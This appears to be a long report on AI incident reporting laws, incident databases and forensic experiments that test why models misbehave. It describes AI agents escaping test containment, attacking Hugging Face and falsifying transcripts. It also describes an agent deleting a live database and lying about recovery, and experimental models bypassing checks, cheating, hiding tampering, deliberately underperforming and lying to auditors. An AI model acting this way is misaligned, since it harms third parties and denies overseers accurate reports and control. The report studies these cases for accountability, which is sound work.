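A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

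New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. An earlier version of New York's law instead set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

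In the case of the deleted monitor, whether the fourth category applies depends on the cause. The company may have to report the incident if the model was trying to escape oversight and hid what it had done, but it has nothing to report if the model deleted the monitor by mistake, because then the model deceived nobody. A company that never investigates the cause can therefore sincerely conclude that the law doesn't apply.

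The EU's definition is broader in some ways. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and promptly report what they know about them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

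*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products built for a particular use, and added the rules on underlying models later. In the original context, "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyberattacks. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules.

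The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more specific requirements. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The required information includes a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards.

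These duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so this duty will have little effect before those dates.

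| Law | Deadline for the first report | What the company must keep | Must it find the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Passages removed from published safety documents, 5 years | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | As in California | No, though the regulator may add requirements |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | As in California, plus audit reports while the model is in service and 5 years more | No |
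| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Documentation of serious incidents, no stated period | Not explicitly |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Information gathered about the incident, at least 5 years | Yes, through its own analysis |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

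### Testing the "forensic gap"

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The statutes largely support this. A report in any of the three states covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but it need not state the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

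The short deadlines make the optional amendment more of a problem. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. If the incident had been reportable and all three laws had been in force, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. On 4 August the outside investigators had transcripts covering only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and they didn't publish their findings until 26 August. A report filed on time would have reflected OpenAI's early understanding of the incident, and OpenAI might never have updated it.

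SB 53 requires developers who redact the safety documents they publish to keep the redacted text for five years. This rule doesn't cover unpublished transcripts or the model checkpoints that produced them, so a company could comply with SB 53 and still delete everything an investigator would need to rerun the model.

LaRoche's argument needs some qualification. California, New York and Illinois each require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. If the framework promised to investigate the cause of every such incident and preserve the transcripts, the company would have a legal duty to do both. But the company writes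 the framework, so it could leave that promise out.

New York also authorises its regulator to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". This could plausibly include the findings of an investigation, which would close part of the gap without a new statute. In Illinois, an independent auditor must review each large developer every year from 2028, with access to all reasonably necessary materials. However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules on frameworks and transparency, not why a particular incident happened. The developer may also forbid the auditor from copying or removing anything, so an investigator years later might find the auditor's conclusions but not the logs that supported them.

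### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Three of the four categories of reportable incident plainly don't fit, because nobody was injured and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

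The fourth category is harder to rule out. Agents got around the controls that isolated them and falsified parts of some transcripts, which looks like deception against the developer. This happened during a test that wasn't designed to elicit deception. The officials' conclusion is therefore most defensible if the incident didn't demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. It also points out that public data doesn't establish whether the internal model behind most of the attack was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

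OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it was uncertain whether the law required it to. If "property" means physical objects, the attack caused no serious harm of the listed kinds. On the Commission's reading, it may have been a serious cybersecurity breach, but the guidelines don't make it entirely clear that such breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI finds support for the wider reading in the guidelines' reference to "self-exfiltration", in which a model is the attacker because it copies out its own weights.

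The Act may also not cover the internal model, because it mainly applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release this one. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model did. This is a sensible reading, since a report that left out the internal model, the main attacker, would be of little use. But under this reading, companies might not have to report an attack carried out entirely by unreleased models.

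OpenAI's other incidents suggest the uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI didn't notify the EU's AI Office of this and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The code requires a root-cause analysis, but GovAI notes that the EU regime doesn't require an independent one. OpenAI and the outside team disagreed about why the agents acted as they did, and even a full EU report could have included only OpenAI's explanation.

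### What Washington added in late 2026

A new federal definition would cover the Hugging Face incident much more easily. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their central term, the "super intelligence control incident", which uses the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence". A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

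Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. This looks like a control incident even if the model did not identify the site as real, so the company can report it before determining whether the cause was misalignment or a mistake.

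Under the definition, the company must still rule out one cause, because the agencies don't treat an event as a control incident if hostile instructions planted in a web page directed the agent's actions. The practices call for companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and analyse the root cause before restarting the system with stronger controls. They also cover near misses. If the practices were compulsory, they would fill most of the gap that LaRoche describes.

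The Justice Department has given companies a different kind of incentive to keep records. In a memo on 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal duty and doesn't require any particular method of record-keeping. The memo's definition of AI is broad enough to include ordinary business software, so it could affect many companies that the state laws don't cover.

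Suppose an AI agent changes the price in a supplier's contract overnight, emails the supplier and places an order. If prosecutors later investigate the deal, they may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct the agent's actions across systems. They may also ask whether the company acted reasonably in choosing zero data retention, and whether it kept other evidence instead.

The memo adds to existing guidance on judging corporate compliance programmes, and those judgements can influence whether prosecutors charge a company. The memo also says that unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability. This may persuade companies to keep records of what they told their agents to do, because they will need those records to argue that an agent's behaviour was unexpected. It is unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that chose zero retention to comply with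 privacy laws.

### When a lawsuit preserves the evidence

An expected lawsuit can create a duty to preserve evidence where the AI statutes don't. In American federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate litigation. If it fails and the lost electronic records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side.

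The most severe penalties require proof that a party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Intent is hard to prove, as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case found. A company that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days, before anyone has complained, probably hasn't violated any duty.

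A court can also order a company to preserve data, as one did in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. The May 2025 order covered all "output log data", but it preserved nothing from API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI didn't store their conversations. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended that September, and the company went back to its usual deletion periods.

The order suited a dispute about whether ChatGPT had reproduced newspaper articles. Someone trying to establish why a model caused harm would need to ask for more, including the system prompt, the scaffolding logs and the checkpoint.

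### Proposals to close the gap

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent reliably to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
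6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect a company that reports from some penalties.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third and fifth recommendations matter most for establishing causes later. The fifth is probably more urgent, because an investigator in 2031 can make up for a poor investigation in 2026 if the transcripts and weights survive. Once they are gone, even a good investigation can't be checked or improved. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which detected the attack days before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

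LawAI has drafted similar changes for California. The draft would make certain observable events reportable even if they cause no harm, including when a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously or circumvents its developer's controls. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The state could compel records and testimony, examine the systems with help from outside experts, and order a company to investigate particular questions.

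California may act on some of this. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, cites cases of agents defeating companies' security protocols. According to LawAI, the order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control. In December, Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the governor was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster.

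### Cost, secrecy, privacy and blame

Much of the industry's opposition has concerned the Illinois audits, but the same arguments apply equally to compulsory investigations. The law firm Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that Illinois had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for the audits. The shortage is real, as OpenAI's outside team had three people, who had to leave most of their reading to an AI model. Cost is a weaker objection because Akerman estimates that the audit rules will apply to perhaps a dozen companies, all with large revenues. Storing a checkpoint and a set of transcripts would cost them very little, and the state could reserve full investigations for the worst incidents.

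Chamber of Progress, another trade group, warned that audits would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. All three state laws already protect trade secrets heavily. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and each state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about the reports once a year. These protections should reassure developers, but they leave historians and injured people with little to examine. Opening the reports to the public on a fixed date would be a reasonable compromise, since most technical secrets lose their value within a few years.

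Keeping more logs also threatens users' privacy, and Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough to protect them. A duty to preserve only the records connected with a known incident would be much less intrusive, but it would fail if the company noticed the incident after the records had been deleted. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and the company detected it only in late September. If a customer whose transcripts were kept for 30 days had been running the model, the relevant transcript would already have been deleted.

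The hardest objection is that a company's report could be used against it. Hoefer observes that a candid report might explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although their employees do. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company may still prefer to write as little as possible, or never to ask its engineers why the model acted as it did.

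American aviation law offers a partial solution. Parties to a civil suit for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's analysis of why its model acted as it did out of evidence, while leaving the transcripts and weights available to the court. Companies would have less reason to avoid looking for the cause, and people harmed by the model could still have their own experts test the explanation.

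## What can incident databases tell a later investigator?

The incident reports that companies file under the new state laws will stay confidential, so an investigator without a subpoena will often have to start with a public database. These databases are good records of what people said about an incident and when, but they are much weaker on why it happened.

### Who collects the cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Editors check the report, then attach it to an existing entry or write a new one of about 500 characters. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. To decide whether the system's role was large enough, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much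 the same way without the system.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. OpenAI models pick out the events that fit the OECD's definition of an incident or hazard. The models then write a title and summary from three of the articles and check the monitor for similar entries.

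The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions. Its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers potential harm but only includes an event "that becomes public". The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's cases by risk, cause and severity, and collects none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified cases at 1,600.

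| Database | How cases get in | Near misses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors check them | Included | About 1,600 incidents in 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software searches the news | Listed separately, as hazards | 10 to 30 new entries a day |
| AIAAIC Repository | People submit reports | Included | More than 850 cases in 2022 |
| MIT tracker | Software copies them from the AI Incident Database | Included | 1,600 incidents |

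The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of entries added to its incident monitor each day. Even the lower figure would mean about 3,650 entries a year, more than twice the AI Incident Database's total, but one event can have several entries in the monitor.

### Labels for harm and labels for cause

A database can correctly label a harm, such as damage to property, even when nobody knows its cause. The AI Incident Database includes a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that mainly classifies harms. Labeling the cause requires evidence about the system itself, which news articles seldom contain.

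The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy tries to classify the causes of incidents. For each incident, an annotator records the system's goal (such as face recognition), the technology behind it and the technical failures that led to the harm. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause, as Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, so each label comes with a degree of confidence. A "known" failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a "potential" one probably did, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF*. The annotator can also attach the passage that supports a label, so a later investigator can judge how strong the evidence was.

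Both grades mean that the cause is more likely than not, so an unlikely but serious cause can only be recorded in a comment. In the earlier worked example, the ambiguous instruction, at 72 percent, might get a "potential" label, but misalignment, at 2 percent, would probably go unrecorded. The failure labels describe technical faults, such as a system that can't cope with conditions unlike its training. They suit mistakes, but can't easily show whether a model knew it was acting against its instructions.

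The MIT fields come closer to matching the four explanations. They record whether reports present an AI or a human as the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and what kind of risk was involved.

| Explanation | Nearest MIT labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (narrow sense) | AI, intentional, "AI pursuing its own goals" | Whether the model knew that nobody wanted the action |
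| Misuse | Human, intentional, malicious actors | Whether the person asked openly or planted instructions |
| Ambiguous instruction | AI or human, unintentional | Any sign that the wording was at fault |
| Mistake | AI, unintentional, lack of capability | What the model failed to realise |

An ambiguous instruction can therefore look exactly like a mistake. The labels for misalignment are unreliable too. In the AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy, 416 of the 988 labeled incidents are marked intentional. Only 281 of the 988 have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other", so at least 127 must combine "intentional" with "AI". At most 8 incidents can be cases of an AI pursuing its own goals, because 253 of the 261 in that part of the taxonomy are classed as lack of capability, though a reader could easily take all 127 for misalignment. In most of the rest, a person probably used AI to do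 something deliberate, such as faking a video, and the software labeled the AI as the cause.

The MIT labels also make intent look clearer than it usually is. An older CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database had an "unclear" label for intent, and 24 of 100 incidents received it. The nearest MIT label, "other", applies to 12 of 988. The two sets contain different incidents, but the language model that assigned the MIT labels from news stories probably assigned some of them without enough evidence.

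In a small pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified ten incidents, then settled their differences. All eight models tested matched the settled cause labels more often than the two experts had originally matched each other. This offers limited reassurance, because the experts and models worked only from the reports in the database. The study tested whether a model interprets a news story as an expert would, and both could be wrong about what happened.

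The AI Incident Database's entry on the Replit agent that deleted a live database, *Incident 1152*, carries the machine-made labels "AI", "unintentional" and "lack of capability". Yet Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands. A model's confession is weak evidence, but it leaves the question of intent open, and the "unintentional" label presents that question as settled.

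The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse", although the user had told the agent not to change anything. It also calls the data loss permanent, but the AI Incident Database's description notes that the agent was wrong to claim that nobody could restore the data.

### One break-in, at least nine entries

A database entry can grow as better evidence arrives, as the one on the Hugging Face break-in did. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Early copies list three sources, a later one lists eight, and *Incident 1604* (2026) now lists twelve, including statements from both companies, reporting by Reuters and the New York Times, and a technical reconstruction from September. The editor's notes have grown into a timeline that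 runs to 25 September.

The entry's description has not changed. According to it, the models got past the limits of their test environment and allegedly "accessed test solutions". It includes no motive, and nobody has applied a cause taxonomy to the entry. The sources include a later OpenAI post about the incident, but neither the company's full technical report nor METR's. Someone who read only the entry would not learn that METR and OpenAI disagreed about the agents' motives.

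The editors were following their own rules. Atherton and McGregor tell them to leave out speculative motives, and to rewrite a description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's part in it. Editors can revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines a core premise, for example by showing that a supposed deepfake was genuine. A dispute about why a model acted isn't enough to justify changing an entry.

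The OECD monitor filed at least eight entries on the same break-in between 21 July and 23 August. They differ on basic facts:

- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July, attributes the attack to a malfunction during testing.
- Four days later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use".
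- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) identifies the AI system as ChatGPT.
- The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no agents left OpenAI's network, in the same summary that describes breaches at other companies.
- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) treats Alabama's investigation as a new event and combines the break-in with incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

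The repetition results from how the monitor works. The software adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The software also writes each summary once, when it creates the entry, so a correction can appear only as another entry. All eight entries predate the reports of 26 August and rely on early news coverage. Someone who only counted the entries might conclude that OpenAI's agents had carried out eight attacks in five weeks.

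### What the entries leave out

News coverage determines much of what gets into these databases. The AI Incident Database's team found some of its first cases by reading the top three pages of Google results for chosen keywords. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that developers and the organisations using their systems rarely reported incidents themselves.

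Events inside a company are especially easy to miss. Only 22 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels happened before deployment. Outsiders seldom hear of such incidents, and the AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that never leave testing, so the low count doesn't show that pre-deployment incidents are rare. If the company in the deleted-monitor case had quietly restored the file, the case would probably not appear in any of the four databases.

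The entries also lack the evidence that could distinguish between the four explanations. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers contribute to these databases voluntarily, so entries usually omit sensitive material such as a model's chain of thought. AI Investigations finds that open databases contain none of the evidence on its checklist for investigators.

The AI Incident Database's editors save the full text of most sources, so an investigator can still read those sources if the original links stop working. But its copy of the September reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack contains only the introduction and a link to the original website. If that site closes, the entry will have only the introduction to its most technical source.

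### How aviation reopens a finding

American aviation also has a public database, but full investigation files support it. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes a docket for each investigation, which can include interviews, test results and maintenance records. Under its rules, the board never officially closes an investigation. A party to the investigation, or anyone with a direct interest in it, can petition the board to change its finding of probable cause. The petition must present new evidence or show that the finding was wrong.

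The US National Transportation Safety Board has changed its finding about the cause of a major accident. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off United Airlines Flight 811 shortly after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers died. In its 1990 report, the board attributed the accident to an improperly latched door and criticised the airline's maintenance. Later that year, searchers recovered the door from the floor of the Pacific. In 1992 the board issued a new report, concluding that a faulty switch or wiring had moved the latches towards the open position after the door was closed.

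That correction required physical evidence, an agency with the authority to make a finding, and a procedure for replacing that finding. An entry in the AI databases can be changed, but there is no agency behind them with a case file to reopen. Atherton and McGregor therefore describe an incident's title as "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that AI still has no standards for reporting incidents or analysing them afterwards. Without such standards, two companies could each publish a "root cause" and mean very different things by the term.

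### What a dated record is good for

Even an entry with no reliable cause can help an investigator by preserving early statements. OpenAI published its first account of the break-in on 21 July 2026 and added an update at the top on 29 July. The AI Incident Database's copy opens without the update, so an investigator can compare the two versions. Editors also record the date they downloaded each source. These records are useful years later, when a company may have rewritten its website and its staff may remember the events differently.

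The entry also gave the date of the attack early on. Its editor inferred 11 July from Hugging Face's remark that the intruder had been active over the weekend, and the later investigations confirmed the date.

Large collections of incidents can reveal patterns that no single case would. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of reported incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Some of this may reflect what journalists find interesting, but the growth in deepfakes is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

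The same counts would be poor priors for the four explanations. Lack of capability accounts for about 26 percent of the incidents with MIT labels, and an AI pursuing its own goals for less than 1 percent. But a journalist can see that a file is missing without knowing why the model deleted it, so a misaligned act could easily enter the database as a malfunction.

The databases are more useful for finding similar cases. The Replit entry, for example, points to an incident from the same month in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. An investigator who obtained the transcripts from both incidents could check whether the two agents made the same kind of error.

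## How can experiments on a saved model show why it acted?

Unlike an air-crash investigator, an investigator who has the transcript, the weights and a copy of the files can put the model back in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. *Model Incrimination* proposes first reading the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted, then testing what each hypothesis predicts. Its researchers now call the problem model forensics, because an investigation may clear a model as well as incriminate it.

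Investigators start by reading the model's chain of thought, which isn't always accurate but suggests explanations they wouldn't have guessed. They then test explanations mainly through environment interventions, changing one feature of the prompt or setting and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Resampling, or rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript, helps them find the moment that mattered.

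*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, recommends writing down two to five rival explanations, such as confusion or role-play. It also advises against words that imply intent unless the strongest grade of evidence supports them. Both rules are useful in incident investigations, because an investigator who considers only sabotage can easily read it into an odd transcript.

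### The practice cases

*Model Incrimination* describes six simulated tasks, built for practice, in which models behave in concerning ways, such as taking shortcuts, cheating or deliberately underperforming. Aditya and Gerson's *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026) reports full results for four tasks of this kind, at least one of which closely resembles a task in *Model Incrimination*. The table lists a coding task from *Model Incrimination*, followed by those four. Most of the models are open-weight ones from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek. Open-weight models allow more kinds of experiment than models available only through an API.

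| Task | Concerning behaviour | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Add a file to a software library full of errors | Kimi K2 Thinking gets around the error check | It avoids work; it thinks the errors should stay; it knowingly defies the user |
| Improve a funding email for a surveillance company | Kimi K2.5 warns the investors | Ethics; law; protecting the investors |
| Take a test and report anything suspicious | DeepSeek R1 hides that someone tampered with the test | It objects to weapons; it sides with an earlier copy of itself; it misunderstands the question |
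| Find a secret number from unreliable hints | Kimi K2 Thinking reads the answer from a file | It knows this is cheating; it thinks this is the intended solution |
| Take a maths test on which a high score has bad consequences for the model | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 get answers wrong on purpose | They want to avoid the consequences; they think the user wants a low score |

### Was Kimi lazy, mistaken or defiant?

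The coding task mentioned earlier is the clearest example of the method. A user asks Kimi K2 Thinking to set up a type checker, a program that finds a common kind of coding error, and then to commit a small file, which means saving it to the project's history. The checker runs before every commit and blocks this one because the library already contains many errors. Kimi can either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypasses the check in 13 percent of runs.

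Kimi's reasoning often mentions that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggests laziness. If laziness is the cause, Kimi should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. They also tested whether Kimi mistakenly believed the errors should stay. If it did, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when given a description of the situation and asked for its opinion, but it never did.

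These results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding effort, but they don't establish whether it knew it was going against the user's wishes. To test this, the researchers let Kimi choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. Only a broad review would find the workaround. A model trying to hide the workaround should choose a narrow review more often after using it than after an honest run, but Kimi did not.

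The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledged that they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. It may also have knowingly broken its instructions but been unwilling to hide it.

The weight of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to detect a misaligned model. Suppose investigators put the probability of misalignment at 20 percent beforehand. If the test would detect 90 percent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one, a negative result lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If it would detect only 30 percent, the probability falls only to about 15 percent. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for Kimi. Investigators could get some idea by giving the same choice to a model they had instructed to hide its shortcuts. If even that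 model chose the broad review, a negative result would not be evidence against misalignment.

### Rerunning the model from a chosen point

In the tampered test, DeepSeek R1 finds a note apparently written by an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had replaced the questions with very easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then fills in a form on whether it noticed anything suspicious, and in 46.9 percent of runs it answers no.

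Aditya and Gerson first checked that R1 understood the question. When they changed the note so that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. They then found an unexpected motive in R1's reasoning, which often included the argument that R1 was the same model as the writer of the note and should therefore act consistently with it. When they changed the note so that a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering for the reason given in the original note, the rate of deception fell from 46.9 percent to 7.4 percent. The rate fell by at most half in the other models they tried.

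The researchers also tested this idea by resampling R1's reasoning. They went to the first sentence that appealed to the earlier copy's identity and had R1 continue from just before it. Whenever R1 wrote another sentence of that kind, they rejected it and made R1 try again. Deception fell from 46.9 percent to 33.0 percent, so the sentences contributed to it, but about 70 percent of the deception remained without them. R1 may have had other reasons, such as its objection to weapons, or the note's authorship may have influenced it in ways it never wrote down. Changing the note's author had nearly three times the effect of removing the sentences, which suggests that the written reasoning explains only part of the deception.

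A finer version of the technique measures the effect of a single sentence. The researchers ran R1 from just before a sentence 50 times and from just after it 50 times, and compared how often it hid the tampering. In one deceptive run, the sentence that raised this rate most, by about 21 percentage points, was a remark that the previous copy had already done the tampering. They scored only two runs this way, so this is supporting evidence at best.

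In a long agent run, investigators also have to find the decisive step, which may not be the step that did the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted demand for a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay and issues the refund. The refund command carries out a decision made in the step before, so a filter on refunds would leave the agent just as easy to manipulate. Language models are unreliable at identifying the decisive step from a transcript. The best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14 percent.

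In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested proposed explanations for an AI agent's failures by restoring a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replacing one of the agent's actions and letting the same agent continue. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck, they also replayed the original action the same number of times and subtracted its success rate. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old one, the new action scores 60 percentage points instead of 80. The best of the 13 AI models that proposed replacements averaged 51.3 points across 62 failed runs, and none of the 13 found a replacement that fixed five of those failures.

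Investigators of a real incident need the same comparison. If they change the prompt, rerun the model and see no attack, they learn little unless they know how often the attack recurs with the original prompt. Canale and Soulis point out that finding an action that would have prevented a failure doesn't necessarily identify its earliest cause. Their method also depends on a fully predictable office, where they could check that every reply matched the original exactly.

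### Asking the model about its own act

In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking has 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1,024, using hints that are wrong 30 percent of the time. The program that gives the hints reveals which file holds the answer, and in 76.8 percent of runs Kimi reads that file. Aditya and Gerson continued some of these runs by asking whether the solution was legitimate. In 16 of 20 cases, Kimi said it was. When they started a new conversation and showed Kimi a record of such a run or a description of the task, it never called the solution legitimate.

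Kimi could evidently recognise the cheating, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its answers during the run. The researchers suggest that it had rationalised what it did. Under the strict definition of misalignment, the main question is still open, because it isn't clear whether Kimi applied what it knew when it read the file. Language models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so the 80 percent may partly reflect the conversation Kimi was continuing.

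The researchers then staged a security audit. They told Kimi that they had no logs and would disqualify any model that had submitted an illegitimate solution. In 4 of 20 cases, Kimi lied, saying it had carried out a search. These lies suggest that Kimi saw a problem when it looked back, but they don't prove that it intended to deceive when it opened the file.

A model may also give sincere-sounding reasons but misstate how much each one influenced it. In the funding-email task, Kimi K2.5 discovered that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and it warned the investors in 65 percent of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors nearly every time and ethics 84 percent of the time. But removing the ethically troubling material cut the warning rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change.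 An investigator who relied on the justifications would have wrongly ranked protecting investors above ethics as a motive.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used direct questions to study a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, continued an attack even in situations where they answered, when asked, that the software maintainer involved was real. This weakens the excuse that they took the maintainer for part of a simulation, but doesn't rule it out, because the question may have made them consider something they had ignored while acting.

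### How many runs are enough

All these experiments depend on counting, and rare behaviour needs very large counts. If a model takes an action with probability p in each independent run, its chance of taking it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

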